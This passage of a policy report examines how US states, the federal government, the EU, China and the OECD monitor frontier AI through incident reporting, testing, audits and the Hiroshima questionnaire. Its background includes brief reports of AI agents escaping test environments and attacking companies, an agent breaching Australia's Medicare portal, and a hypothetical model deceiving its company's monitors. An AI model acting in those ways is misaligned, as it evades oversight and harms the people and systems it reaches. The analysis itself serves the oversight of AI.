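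### Testing and regulating in one office

Companies may be more open with testers who can't punish them. If CAISI could fine developers or block their models, they might give it less time with unreleased versions, leave safeguards on during tests, or stop sending engineers to explain the results. This is a good reason to keep a body that relies on voluntary access separate from the regulator.

CAISI is less separate from regulators than it looks, because it belongs to the department that imposed the export controls. A developer that gives CAISI a model is therefore giving information to a department that can force the model off the market. After the ban, Anthropic nevertheless promised the government earlier access and more help. That may mean companies will cooperate with a body linked to a regulator, but the government had just used its power against Anthropic, and a company under less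 pressure might have offered less.

The European Union relies less on goodwill, because the Commission can demand access to a model. Companies may still stop helping its officials informally if they see every question as the start of an enforcement case. A government could limit this problem by dividing the work, as aviation does, so that testers have a legal right of access and a different office handles penalties.

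## How national and sub-national governments divide the work

In the United States, the federal government tests frontier models, while the states collect most of the reports on them. CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers, but no law requires them to report to it, and Third Way notes that the federal government does not regulate frontier development. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report but have no testing institutes. In the European Union, a central office supervises the models, and national authorities supervise most of their uses. In China, provincial regulators screen AI services before the national regulator registers them.

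### Why California could act first

American states can usually legislate on a subject until Congress stops them, and Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risks from AI when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. California is also home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to the Governor of California (2025), so its officials can easily take developers to court and its law can protect many of their staff. The Carnegie Endowment calls California one of the two jurisdictions with the greatest capacity to make binding policy for frontier AI.

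A state can regulate AI developers based elsewhere. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains that the three laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use. A company could avoid the laws by withdrawing its products, but it would lose a lot of business. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states have about 20% of the US population and about 40% of the country's AI market. The market figure may be too high because the lawmakers wanted the laws to look important, but even half that share would be hard to give up.

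Developers train a model once for the whole country, so a company that writes a safety framework for California will normally use it everywhere. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and said the three states "are beginning to create a de facto national framework". According to Mondaq, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match all three laws on the day the Illinois House passed the bill.

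California succeeded partly by requiring less of developers than it had tried to before. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. The Carnegie Endowment found that after the veto, the main bills in California, New York and Michigan emphasized transparency more and liability less. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over technical rules and prior approval, which leaves companies free to experiment. In Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, still objected that developers would have to spend time and money on hypothetical risks.

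### The three state offices

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| What it receives from developers | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus disclosure statements | The same as New York, plus full audit reports from 2028 |
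| Expertise | An AI adviser on loan from a non-profit | Financial and cybersecurity regulators, plus staff paid for by developers' fees | Emergency, security and nuclear safety staff |
| What it publishes | Anonymised yearly totals from January 2027 | Yearly reports from January 2028 | Anonymised yearly totals from January 2029 |

Cal OES coordinates the state's response to earthquakes, fires and other disasters. Its AI adviser, Michael Chen, started in June 2026 after working at METR, and he helped write the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. According to the California Council on Science and Technology's *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (2026), he reports to the commander of the state's cybersecurity centre. His work includes reviewing the companies' assessments of internal risk and preparing plans for AI emergencies. A second adviser,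 Justin Norman, works at the Department of Technology on the definitions and thresholds in the law. The council, a non-profit, formally employs both advisers. This gives the state independent advice, but the arrangement could end if the council ran out of money for it.

If six large developers each send four summaries a year, Cal OES will receive 24 summaries annually, plus any incident reports. One capable adviser can read 24 summaries but can hardly check them.

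New York put its new office for overseeing frontier AI developers in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department has required those companies to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017, so it has experience with hurried first reports and how to follow them up. It can also charge developers for the cost of the office. If eight companies registered and the office hired 20 specialists at $250,000 each, the cost would be $5 million a year, or $625,000 per company. That is at most 0.125% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to register.

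Illinois will collect the most revealing documents. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, a state agency and the attorney general will receive the auditors' full reports, while the public sees redacted summaries. Only the attorney general can bring a civil case. The agency also runs the state's nuclear safety programme, so its staff have experience monitoring a dangerous industry that the federal government regulates.

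### "Trust but verify"

California's SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach set out in a report by Bommasani and colleagues, which the state commissioned in 2024. Companies design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, and public bodies check it. The approach works only if somebody does this checking, but it suits a state with few technical staff because officials don't need to write detailed rules for a technology that may soon change.

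Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 lacks that second half because the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough".

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues, defends the approach as a first step and recommends that California also strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure that government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. The study also describes how to sort incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape the law for years. An office with one adviser has to decide which report to read first, and it could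 start with incidents that might still harm people outside the company.

AEI, a right-leaning research institute, also treats mandated transparency as the starting point, partly because a transparency law holds developers to their own safety commitments. A state cannot determine from either study's conclusion how much verification is enough.

Newsom has since moved much closer to the bill he vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he ordered Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency to recommend stronger laws after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other companies. The agencies published their recommendations on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline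 standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further recommendations that would improve monitoring:

- developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the definition would cover more kinds of incident;
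- they would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development;
- the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself;
- contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.

Disclosure of computing would give Cal OES a number to track each quarter, which the current summaries need not include. Assigning auditors would reduce the pressure on them to please their clients. The most contentious recommendation is a power to order an emergency shutdown when a developer cannot or will not contain a dangerous system. That power would let California go beyond monitoring and restrict models that people use across the country.

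### How the European Union divides supervision

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. A developer therefore answers to one supervisor for its model instead of 27 national ones. National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on how people use AI, for instance in hiring or medical devices. These authorities are closer to the employers and manufacturers involved, and many already supervise those companies under other laws. The AI Office can also supervise a product when the same company makes both the product and the model inside it, as with many chatbots.

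Investigators may need information from both levels. Suppose that, once the Act's rules on high-risk uses apply, a bank in Spain adopts a lending tool built on an American model, and the Spanish authority suspects that the tool discriminates. The tool's maker may not know enough about the model to answer the authority's questions. Under Article 75 of the Act, the authority can ask the AI Office, which must reply within 30 days with the information it considers relevant. National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model's developer. The Act requires officials at both levels to protect trade secrets.

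An American state has no comparable right to ask CAISI for anything. The European arrangement also avoids conflicting rules for models, but it depends heavily on the AI Office. If the office is slow or lenient, a national authority can press it to act but cannot enforce the model rules in its place. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities.

### Provincial screening in China

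China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a service offered to the public that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register before launch. The company applies to its provincial internet regulator. Provincial officials check the documents, can test the service, and forward the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which does its own review. By the end of 2024, the national regulator had registered 302 services. An app built on a registered model usually needs only a lighter provincial registration, and provinces had recorded 105 of those by then.

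Technical guidance from 2024 tells a company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test its service on at least 1,000 of them. The service must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. These tests mainly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, so a model that was very good at hacking might pass easily. The registration rules also exclude models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, including models it uses only internally.

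Having provincial offices review applications first gives the national regulator many more staff and gives companies a nearby office to deal with. Provinces also compete for AI companies, which could tempt a local office to approve a weak application. The second review in Beijing guards against that. Democracies would have good reason to reject tests of political content, but they could adopt a two-stage review.

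Since November 2025, China's rules for cybersecurity incidents have required most companies that run networks to report a significant incident to the provincial regulator within four hours. The provincial regulator must pass the most serious reports to the national regulator within one hour. The American state laws let offices forward incident reports to the federal government but don't require them to.

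### One report for several governments

A common form is the simplest way to reduce duplicate work. The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, so their offices could agree on one form covering everything any of them needs. The developer would complete it once and send it to all three. American investment advisers already use a shared electronic system to file with the federal regulator and the states. Deadlines would still differ, but a developer that met the shortest one would meet them all.

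A new federal rule could also replace some state filings. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how the states' equivalence provisions would work:

1. The state office identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirement.
2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal standard instead.
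3. The state treats the developer as compliant for as long as it meets that standard.
4. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. Current federal arrangements seem unlikely to qualify, because the testing framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and unpublished, and the order's public terms do not require incident reporting.

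SB 53 lets Cal OES approve a federal rule even if California would receive no reports under it. Developers could then report only to the federal government, and Cal OES would lose the information the law was meant to provide. The office could avoid this by approving a federal rule only after the federal agency had agreed to share the reports.

These provisions may also help the state laws survive legal challenges. Courts sometimes find that Congress has implicitly displaced a state law, for example because nobody can obey both laws or because the state law obstructs a federal aim. Morrison Foerster suggests a court would be less likely to find such a conflict if the state already accepts compliance with the federal standard.

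### Sharing confidential information

Suppose that in March 2028 a developer in San Francisco finds that a model it uses only internally has deceived the company's monitors in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must tell California, New York and Illinois. CAISI might have tested an earlier version and know how to interpret the behaviour, but it will learn of the incident only if the company or one of the states chooses to tell it.

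A written agreement between the states and CAISI could make that call automatic. It would need to settle a few practical matters:

- which reports the states pass on, and how quickly;
- who may read them, and whether those people need security clearance;
- whether agencies may use them to punish the company;
- how officials answer requests under public records laws.

The last item needs particular care because a state's exemption from its own public records law does not bind a federal agency. Federal law has a separate exemption for confidential business information, which would probably cover most of an incident report, but the agency holding the report would have to apply it.

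The federal government faces a different obstacle in sharing information with the states, because it classifies some of its tests. But some state emergency and homeland security officials already hold federal clearances, so California and Illinois may find it easier to receive classified warnings than New York, which gave the job to a financial regulator.

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps control of reactor safety, but most states have signed agreements to regulate many other uses of radioactive material, and the NRC periodically reviews their work. Illinois signed its agreement in 1987 and also has inspectors who work alongside the NRC's at nuclear plants. In AI, the federal government could similarly keep classified testing and let states with competent offices handle reports. The comparison is imperfect because Congress created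 the nuclear system by law, whereas CAISI has no statute of its own.

Building trust may be harder than arranging clearances, because states would be sending their reports to a federal government that has threatened to challenge state AI laws in court.

### State use of federal tests

The states could get more from their reports if they could compare them with independent test results. CAISI's evaluations would be the obvious source, but CAISI stopped publishing them in June 2026. It could still give state advisers confidential copies. Chen has worked with CAISI, so California at least has someone who could interpret the results.

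A state could also get government test results from the companies. Large developers must already summarise the role of outside evaluators in their release reports, and a legislature could require them to add the results of any government test, with dangerous details removed. CAISI's agreements would have to allow this disclosure. Meanwhile, state officials can read what Britain's AISI publishes about American models.

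State law could also give voluntary federal standards some legal force without any action by Congress. According to the Governor of California's summary (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company has incorporated national and international standards. If CAISI published a standard for testing models before internal use and a company promised in its framework to follow it, California could penalise the company if it didn't. But a state that relied entirely on federal tests and standards would lose them if an administration stopped producing them.

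### The dispute over preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill. The California Report came out two weeks earlier, while Congress was debating the ban. It argues, in a passage quoted by Government Technology, that states can meet their own residents' needs while leaving room for federal action, provided the federal rules offer comparable protection.

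Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing an executive order in December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws. It also threatened some states' federal broadband funding. The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026. By June, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

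The Justice Department created a broader Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review, the new task force absorbs the work of the January task force and coordinates the department's civil lawsuits about AI. It also organises criminal enforcement, is the department's main contact with Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, and advises on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It may therefore help decide both whether to sue California and what federal law should replace California's. Its effect is uncertain because much of the memorandum concerns crime, fraud and foreign misuse of AI.

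An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The federal government has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. It might argue that SB 53 burdens trade between states too heavily, or that it unconstitutionally forces companies to speak. The first argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that restricted the sale of pork from other states. The court held that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how businesses elsewhere operate. The second argument is less settled, since the frontier AI laws require companies to publish their views on risk.

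Congress could decide directly how federal and state governments divide the work. The draft Great American AI Act, released on 4 June, would apply the states' approach to frontier models nationally. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that the bill would preempt certain state laws on AI development for three years but leave much of the current patchwork of state laws in place. Transformer reports that most Democrats considered the preemption clause too broad.

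The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is strongest for rules on the use of AI, which the draft would change least. State legislatures considered more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, on subjects from companion chatbots to automated hiring decisions. The three frontier laws are a tiny part of that total and closely resemble one another. A clause limited to AI development could displace them and still leave companies with many different rules on the use of AI.

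### The case for one national rule

Frontier models are more of a national concern than most state matters, because a model that helps to build a weapon endangers people everywhere. Three states with a fifth of the population should not set the rules for the rest, since voters in Texas, for example, have no say over California's legislature. Companies also need to know which government decides. If California gained the power to shut down models, it could force a company to switch off one that federal agencies were using.

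The federal government also has expertise that states lack. Its intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are trying to steal models, scientists at its laboratories understand nuclear and biological weapons, and CAISI has tested unreleased models. Cal OES, by contrast, has one AI adviser. A single law could send the companies' reports to people who can connect them with secret intelligence.

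Several developers that accept regulation want it to be federal. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic supported SB 53, but its co-founder Jack Clark called federal standards important to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a June proposal by OpenAI for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the main state laws into federal law, strengthen CAISI, and then preempt the states. This is the most persuasive version of the case for federal regulation, because it would replace the state rules instead of leaving a gap.

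The value of a federal standard copied from state law depends on which rules Congress copies and whether it updates them. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to using SB 53 as the federal standard because the whole country would then have a law without systematic verification. Congress could reduce this danger by setting a minimum that states may exceed, as American health privacy law does, instead of a ceiling. Companies would have fewer reasons to support a minimum, since each state could still add requirements.

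### The case for state laws

States can try different rules before anyone imposes them on the whole country. New York will test registration and Illinois will test annual audits, and other governments can see which produces useful evidence. In a Carnegie study, Ziosi and colleagues also expect California's experience to inform federal policy. Federal preemption could end these trials too early. If in March 2027 Congress passed a three-year preemption clause that covered audits, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement until March 2030, more than two years after the first audits were due to begin.

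Sending reports to several offices also provides some protection if one fails. If all reports had gone to CAISI, the administration that stopped CAISI from publishing could also have cut off the public's information about the reports, but a president cannot dismiss the head of Cal OES. Having several recipients protects against neglect and political pressure but not deception, because a misleading summary would probably mislead all three states in the same way.

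The most immediate argument is that the federal government has no equivalent law. According to WTOP News, Governor Pritzker said when he signed the Illinois act that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. If Congress preempted the states without creating its own reporting duties, governments in the United States would know less about frontier AI than they do now.

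States can also use older laws. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of misleading consumers and withholding information from regulators. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. A preemption clause aimed at AI development laws might not block such cases. But Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology calls the legal arguments novel and untested, and a lawsuit over a breach comes too late to prevent it.

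On balance, the arguments favour a federal law that requires reports and gives the states access to them, but not preempting state laws before that law is in place. The case for preemption will be stronger if states move from collecting information to ordering shutdowns, because conflicting orders do more damage than duplicate reporting requirements.

### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

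Rubio-Licht interprets the midterm elections as a success for candidates who favoured AI safety and opposed data centres, and expects pressure for stricter rules. Voters had many other reasons for their choices, so the results are an uncertain guide to what Congress will do. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so any preemption clause would probably need support from both parties. Transformer suggested that Congress might take up part of the Great American AI Act after the elections, but it has little time before unpassed bills lapse in January. A narrower clause paired with federal reporting duties seems more likely to attract Democrats than the June draft.

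California may change its law sooner. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted bills based on the new recommendations and wanted them passed within 30 days, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators return on 7 December, which leaves them little more than two weeks. In a regular session, California's constitution also bars a house from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the house's members vote to waive the delay. Without a waiver, a bill introduced on 7 December would have to wait until 7 January, three days after Newsom hands over to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. Newsom could avoid the wait by calling a special session, which he suggested in September. Otherwise, Becerra may have to decide whether California gets its shutdown power.

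## What the OECD and the G7 contribute

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of 38 mostly high-income countries, collects statistics, compares policies and negotiates common standards. California can fine a developer that publishes a false safety framework, and the European Commission can demand a developer's documents, but the OECD, like most international organisations, can't compel a company to do anything. It can send out questionnaires, publish the answers in one place and get governments to agree on definitions.

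Agreed definitions can shape national laws. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words, and the definition of an AI model in California's SB 53 is similar. Lawyers can therefore compare the two laws without first working out whether they refer to the same technology.

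The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The G7 has no permanent staff, so it asked the OECD to follow up on its 2023 agreement on AI. The OECD now runs a questionnaire for AI companies, a database of AI incidents reported in the news, and a common format for incident reports.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

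The G7 countries started a process at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima to respond to the rapid spread of generative AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review of this Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), recounts what followed. In December 2023, ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on them. In March 2024, they committed to monitoring the code and, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), called on the OECD to work out how. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025.

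The questions cover seven themes, including risk evaluation, information security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD publishes each report in full. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the rules. A company must attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and must report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They don't check whether the answers are true, and a listing on the OECD's site doesn't certify that a company follows the code.

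The OECD can remove a company from the list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. But the OECD's staff don't look for discrepancies, so a journalist, an employee or a regulator would have to find them.

### The first 25 reports

Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD (2025) listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu among the organisations that filed. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20 reports, and Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24. Of those 24, nine came from Japan, seven from the United States and eight from six other countries. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees, and three from organisations with fewer than ten. Many respondents were telecoms operators, consultancies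 or IT service firms, so the reports contain more information about how companies use AI than about how they train frontier models.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Some respondents answered as developers and others as users of AI.

Bogen and colleagues also found that some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave the least detail. Several developers of large general-purpose models relied heavily on their published policies and were vague about how these worked in practice. Some answered mainly with links, which makes changes hard to track because a company can rewrite or delete the linked page. Across all the reports, few respondents gave figures such as error rates, and most didn't clearly separate what they already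 did from what they planned. The lack of detail was partly due to the questions, many of which covered whether a company did something but not how.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the review, and one of the review's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. But the findings don't make large developers look good, and anyone can check them against the published reports.

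### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, mostly required free-text answers. The new one combines tick-boxes with written explanations, and suggests which questions suit companies that build models, build applications or only use them. The OECD hoped these changes would attract smaller companies.

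Several of the questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* would interest a government that monitors frontier AI:

- how the company decides that a severe risk is unreasonable;
- who can approve the deployment of a model, and what evidence they need;
- whether a national AI safety or security institute has taken part in testing;
- which security measures the company uses during tests, such as restricting internet access;
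- how it controls agents, from limits on the tools they can use to logs of their actions.

Tick-boxes make answers easier to count but can hide large differences. If one company hired outsiders to attack its model for two days and another did so for three months, both would tick "independent third-party red teaming". A developer could also truthfully tick the box for isolated test environments and still have agents escape from one, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

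The revision seems to have widened participation somewhat. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade publication Alliancy, had called the first year's results modest. When the new version appeared, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 organisations that had pledged to use it. The list published by the OECD (2026) includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but also a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. It omits Anthropic and Google, which both reported in 2025, as well as Meta and xAI, although a company can report without pledging first.

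By the end of September, 31 organisations had reported, so at least 26 of the 57 had not yet kept their pledge. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next full analysis, but in November its *Inside AI risk management* gave the cut-off as 15 January 2027.

### What companies report about agents

Twenty-six of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, according to *Governing agentic AI*, which OECD staff published on 1 December 2026. Some have a handful of agents for internal research, while others have built agents into thousands of product releases. Uses of the agents include customer service, legal research and healthcare.

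| What the organisation reports | Number out of 26 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| How its risk management covers agents throughout their life | 16 | 62% |
| Risk assessments of the whole system, not just the model | 8 | 31% |

The last row is probably the most important for governments. Assessing a whole system means examining what tools an agent can use, what data it can reach and which other systems it connects to. The agent was able to enter Australia's Medicare portal because it had both a route to the portal and the skill to get in. A company that tested only the model's skill could have missed the route.

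These figures cover 26 organisations that reported voluntarily, and a firm with nine employees counts as much as a frontier developer. Companies that take risk management seriously may be more likely to report, so the shares among all companies could be lower. The figures could also understate some practices, since a company may assess whole systems without mentioning it. The results are most useful as a list of practices that a regulator could ask every frontier developer about.

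### Severe risk in the questionnaire and in law

A large developer might test each new model on a simulated company network and require extra safeguards if the model can take the network over. In its Hiroshima report, the developer can tick a box to say it has thresholds for dangerous capabilities, then describe them or link to its safety framework. The laws in California and Europe require it to do more.

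| | Hiroshima framework 2.0 | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Eligible organisations that choose to | Large frontier developers | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Thresholds | Describes them, or another way of deciding | Describes how it defines and assesses them | Sorts risks into tiers and says which it accepts |
| Results for a particular model | Not required | Summary at release | Full assessment before release |
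| Forecast of when the next tier will be reached | No | No | Yes |
| Who can read it | The public | The public, with redactions | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | Removal from the list | $1 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the false statement answers a formal request |

If the developer skipped the network test for one model, California's attorney general could seek a penalty against the company for breaking its own framework. The OECD could only remove the company from its list. The developer would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessments in California when it released the model, whereas its next Hiroshima report might be 11 months away. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies update their reports after a major incident or a large gain in capability, which would shorten that delay.

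However, the OECD's questionnaire has a wider scope than SB 53, which covers only catastrophic risks. The OECD also asks about privacy, copyright and fairness. It asks companies for examples of uses of their systems that could pose an unreasonable or intolerable risk, and lets them say what they consider unreasonable. It also collects answers from companies that no frontier law covers, including firms that build products on other companies' models.

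The questionnaire adds less for the largest developers. California already requires them to publish safety frameworks, and several of them linked to similar documents in their first reports. The questions about who approves a deployment and what role government institutes played in testing are more likely to produce new information.

### Objections and benefits

A Hiroshima report shows what a company is willing to claim, but a government can't rely on it as proof that the company is safe. The company writes the report, and nobody at the OECD verifies it. A firm with something to hide can also choose not to take part. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies say which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who checked them, and what they found. Illinois's audits could supply some of this information from 2028.

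Participation is also limited. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework had filed a report by the time of the review. To report, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group now joined to the OECD's AI work), or that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI appear to be ineligible. The review also found that organisations from 13 of the 57 countries in the G7's wider Friends Group, including the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Nigeria, could not take part. Opening the framework to the whole Friends Group would be much easier than bringing in China.

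The strongest argument for the framework is that it takes little effort and works across borders. Governments didn't have to pass a law to create it, and a country with no frontier developer can read the answers as easily as the United States can. Companies can also reuse documents they have prepared for regulators. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80% of the new questions refer to requirements that the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice also cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with them. This is about 46% of all the new questions, so a company that complies with the EU rules would have a good start but would still need to write some new material.

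Nobody has measured the cost of compliance well. The OECD asks companies an optional question about the staff time and money they spend on it, and the answers could help legislators estimate what a compulsory scheme would cost.

Comparable answers would be the main benefit, and version 2.0 should provide more of them. A shared questionnaire also gives companies common terms for their practices, so officials in Tokyo and Brussels can discuss the same thing. But comparisons can discourage companies that would look bad in them from taking part. Bogen and colleagues cite interviews by University of Tokyo researchers in which participants objected to ranking or scoring the reports. Governments could offset this by rewarding participation, for example by counting a detailed report in a company's favour when buying AI systems. This would have little downside, provided that officials read the reports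 and didn't merely check that one existed.

### The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor

The OECD also gathers information that companies have not volunteered. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a public database of events in the news. The OECD says that it draws on 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the stories become entries:

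1. The monitor retrieves events tagged with topics such as machine learning or facial recognition from Event Registry, a commercial service that groups news stories by event.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to an incident or hazard.
3. A larger model, GPT-4o, classifies the remaining events as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
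4. The two models then classify individual articles in the same way.

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give the OECD's definitions. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
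- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. These definitions are much broader than those in the American state laws. The Medicare breach probably wasn't reportable in California, but the OECD would probably count it as at least a hazard. If the agent had reached private records and violated Australians' privacy rights, the breach would be an incident. The definition of a hazard also covers many near misses, which the state laws mostly ignore.

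The monitor can record only what journalists publish, which is its main weakness. It couldn't have shown the Medicare breach before a journalist found out, and it will miss most failures that stay inside a company. It can also lose incidents through software error, because any incident the small model wrongly removes never reaches the larger one.

Trends in the data are difficult to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall while its incidents increase. For example, if stories about cyberattacks rose from 100 a month to 150 while stories about all AI incidents rose from 1,000 to 3,000, the share for cyberattacks would drop from 10% to 5%. The OECD's *Event Registry data* adds that the monitor used a different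 method before November 2024, so a change in the data around that date may reflect the new method more than a real change in incidents.

A government can still use the monitor as an inexpensive way to notice events abroad and find several examples of the same failure. It should not treat the number of entries as a measure of how dangerous AI has become.

### The common format for incident reports

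Confidential reports to governments could fill some of these gaps, but only if different countries' reports contain similar information. Perset and colleagues propose a common format. They collected 88 possible fields from four existing systems, including a portal for product recalls, and reduced them to 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the systems, and the rest add detail.

Only seven fields are mandatory:

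- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system was related to it, for example as a direct cause or a contributing factor;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster;
- the type of harm.

The form's optional fields include the date, the country, the developer, the name and version of the AI system, the number of people affected, the system's autonomy, the steps needed to reproduce the incident, and what anyone has done about it. This makes sense for reports from the public, since a bystander might not know which model was involved, but it lets developers leave out too much. OpenAI could have filled in every mandatory field about the Medicare breach without mentioning Australia or the model.

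Perset and colleagues expect authorities to adapt the format and make more fields mandatory. A frontier AI regulator should require at least the incident date, country, developer and model version. It should also add a separate field for the date the developer detected the incident. With both dates, officials could compare how long different companies take to detect incidents.

Official use of the format seems limited so far. The paper encourages national authorities to test it, and the OECD planned to let people use it to submit reports to its monitor. The European Commission has shown the clearest government interest. Its draft guidance is meant to align with the format, but only for high-risk AI systems, not frontier models. If the three American states agreed on a joint form, they could include the OECD's fields without changing which incidents developers have to report.

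### Recognition in national law

None of the frontier laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU lets a developer submit a Hiroshima report in place of the documents the law requires. The states' equivalence clauses apply to federal standards, not international ones. The EU's AI Act directs the AI Office to take international approaches into account in its codes of practice, and Japan's 2025 AI law directs the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, but neither law makes answering the OECD's questionnaire mandatory.

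A company could give part of the Hiroshima code some legal force by promising, in its Californian safety framework, to follow that part. The promise would need to be specific enough for a court to judge whether the company had kept it. A company could do the same with a voluntary federal standard.

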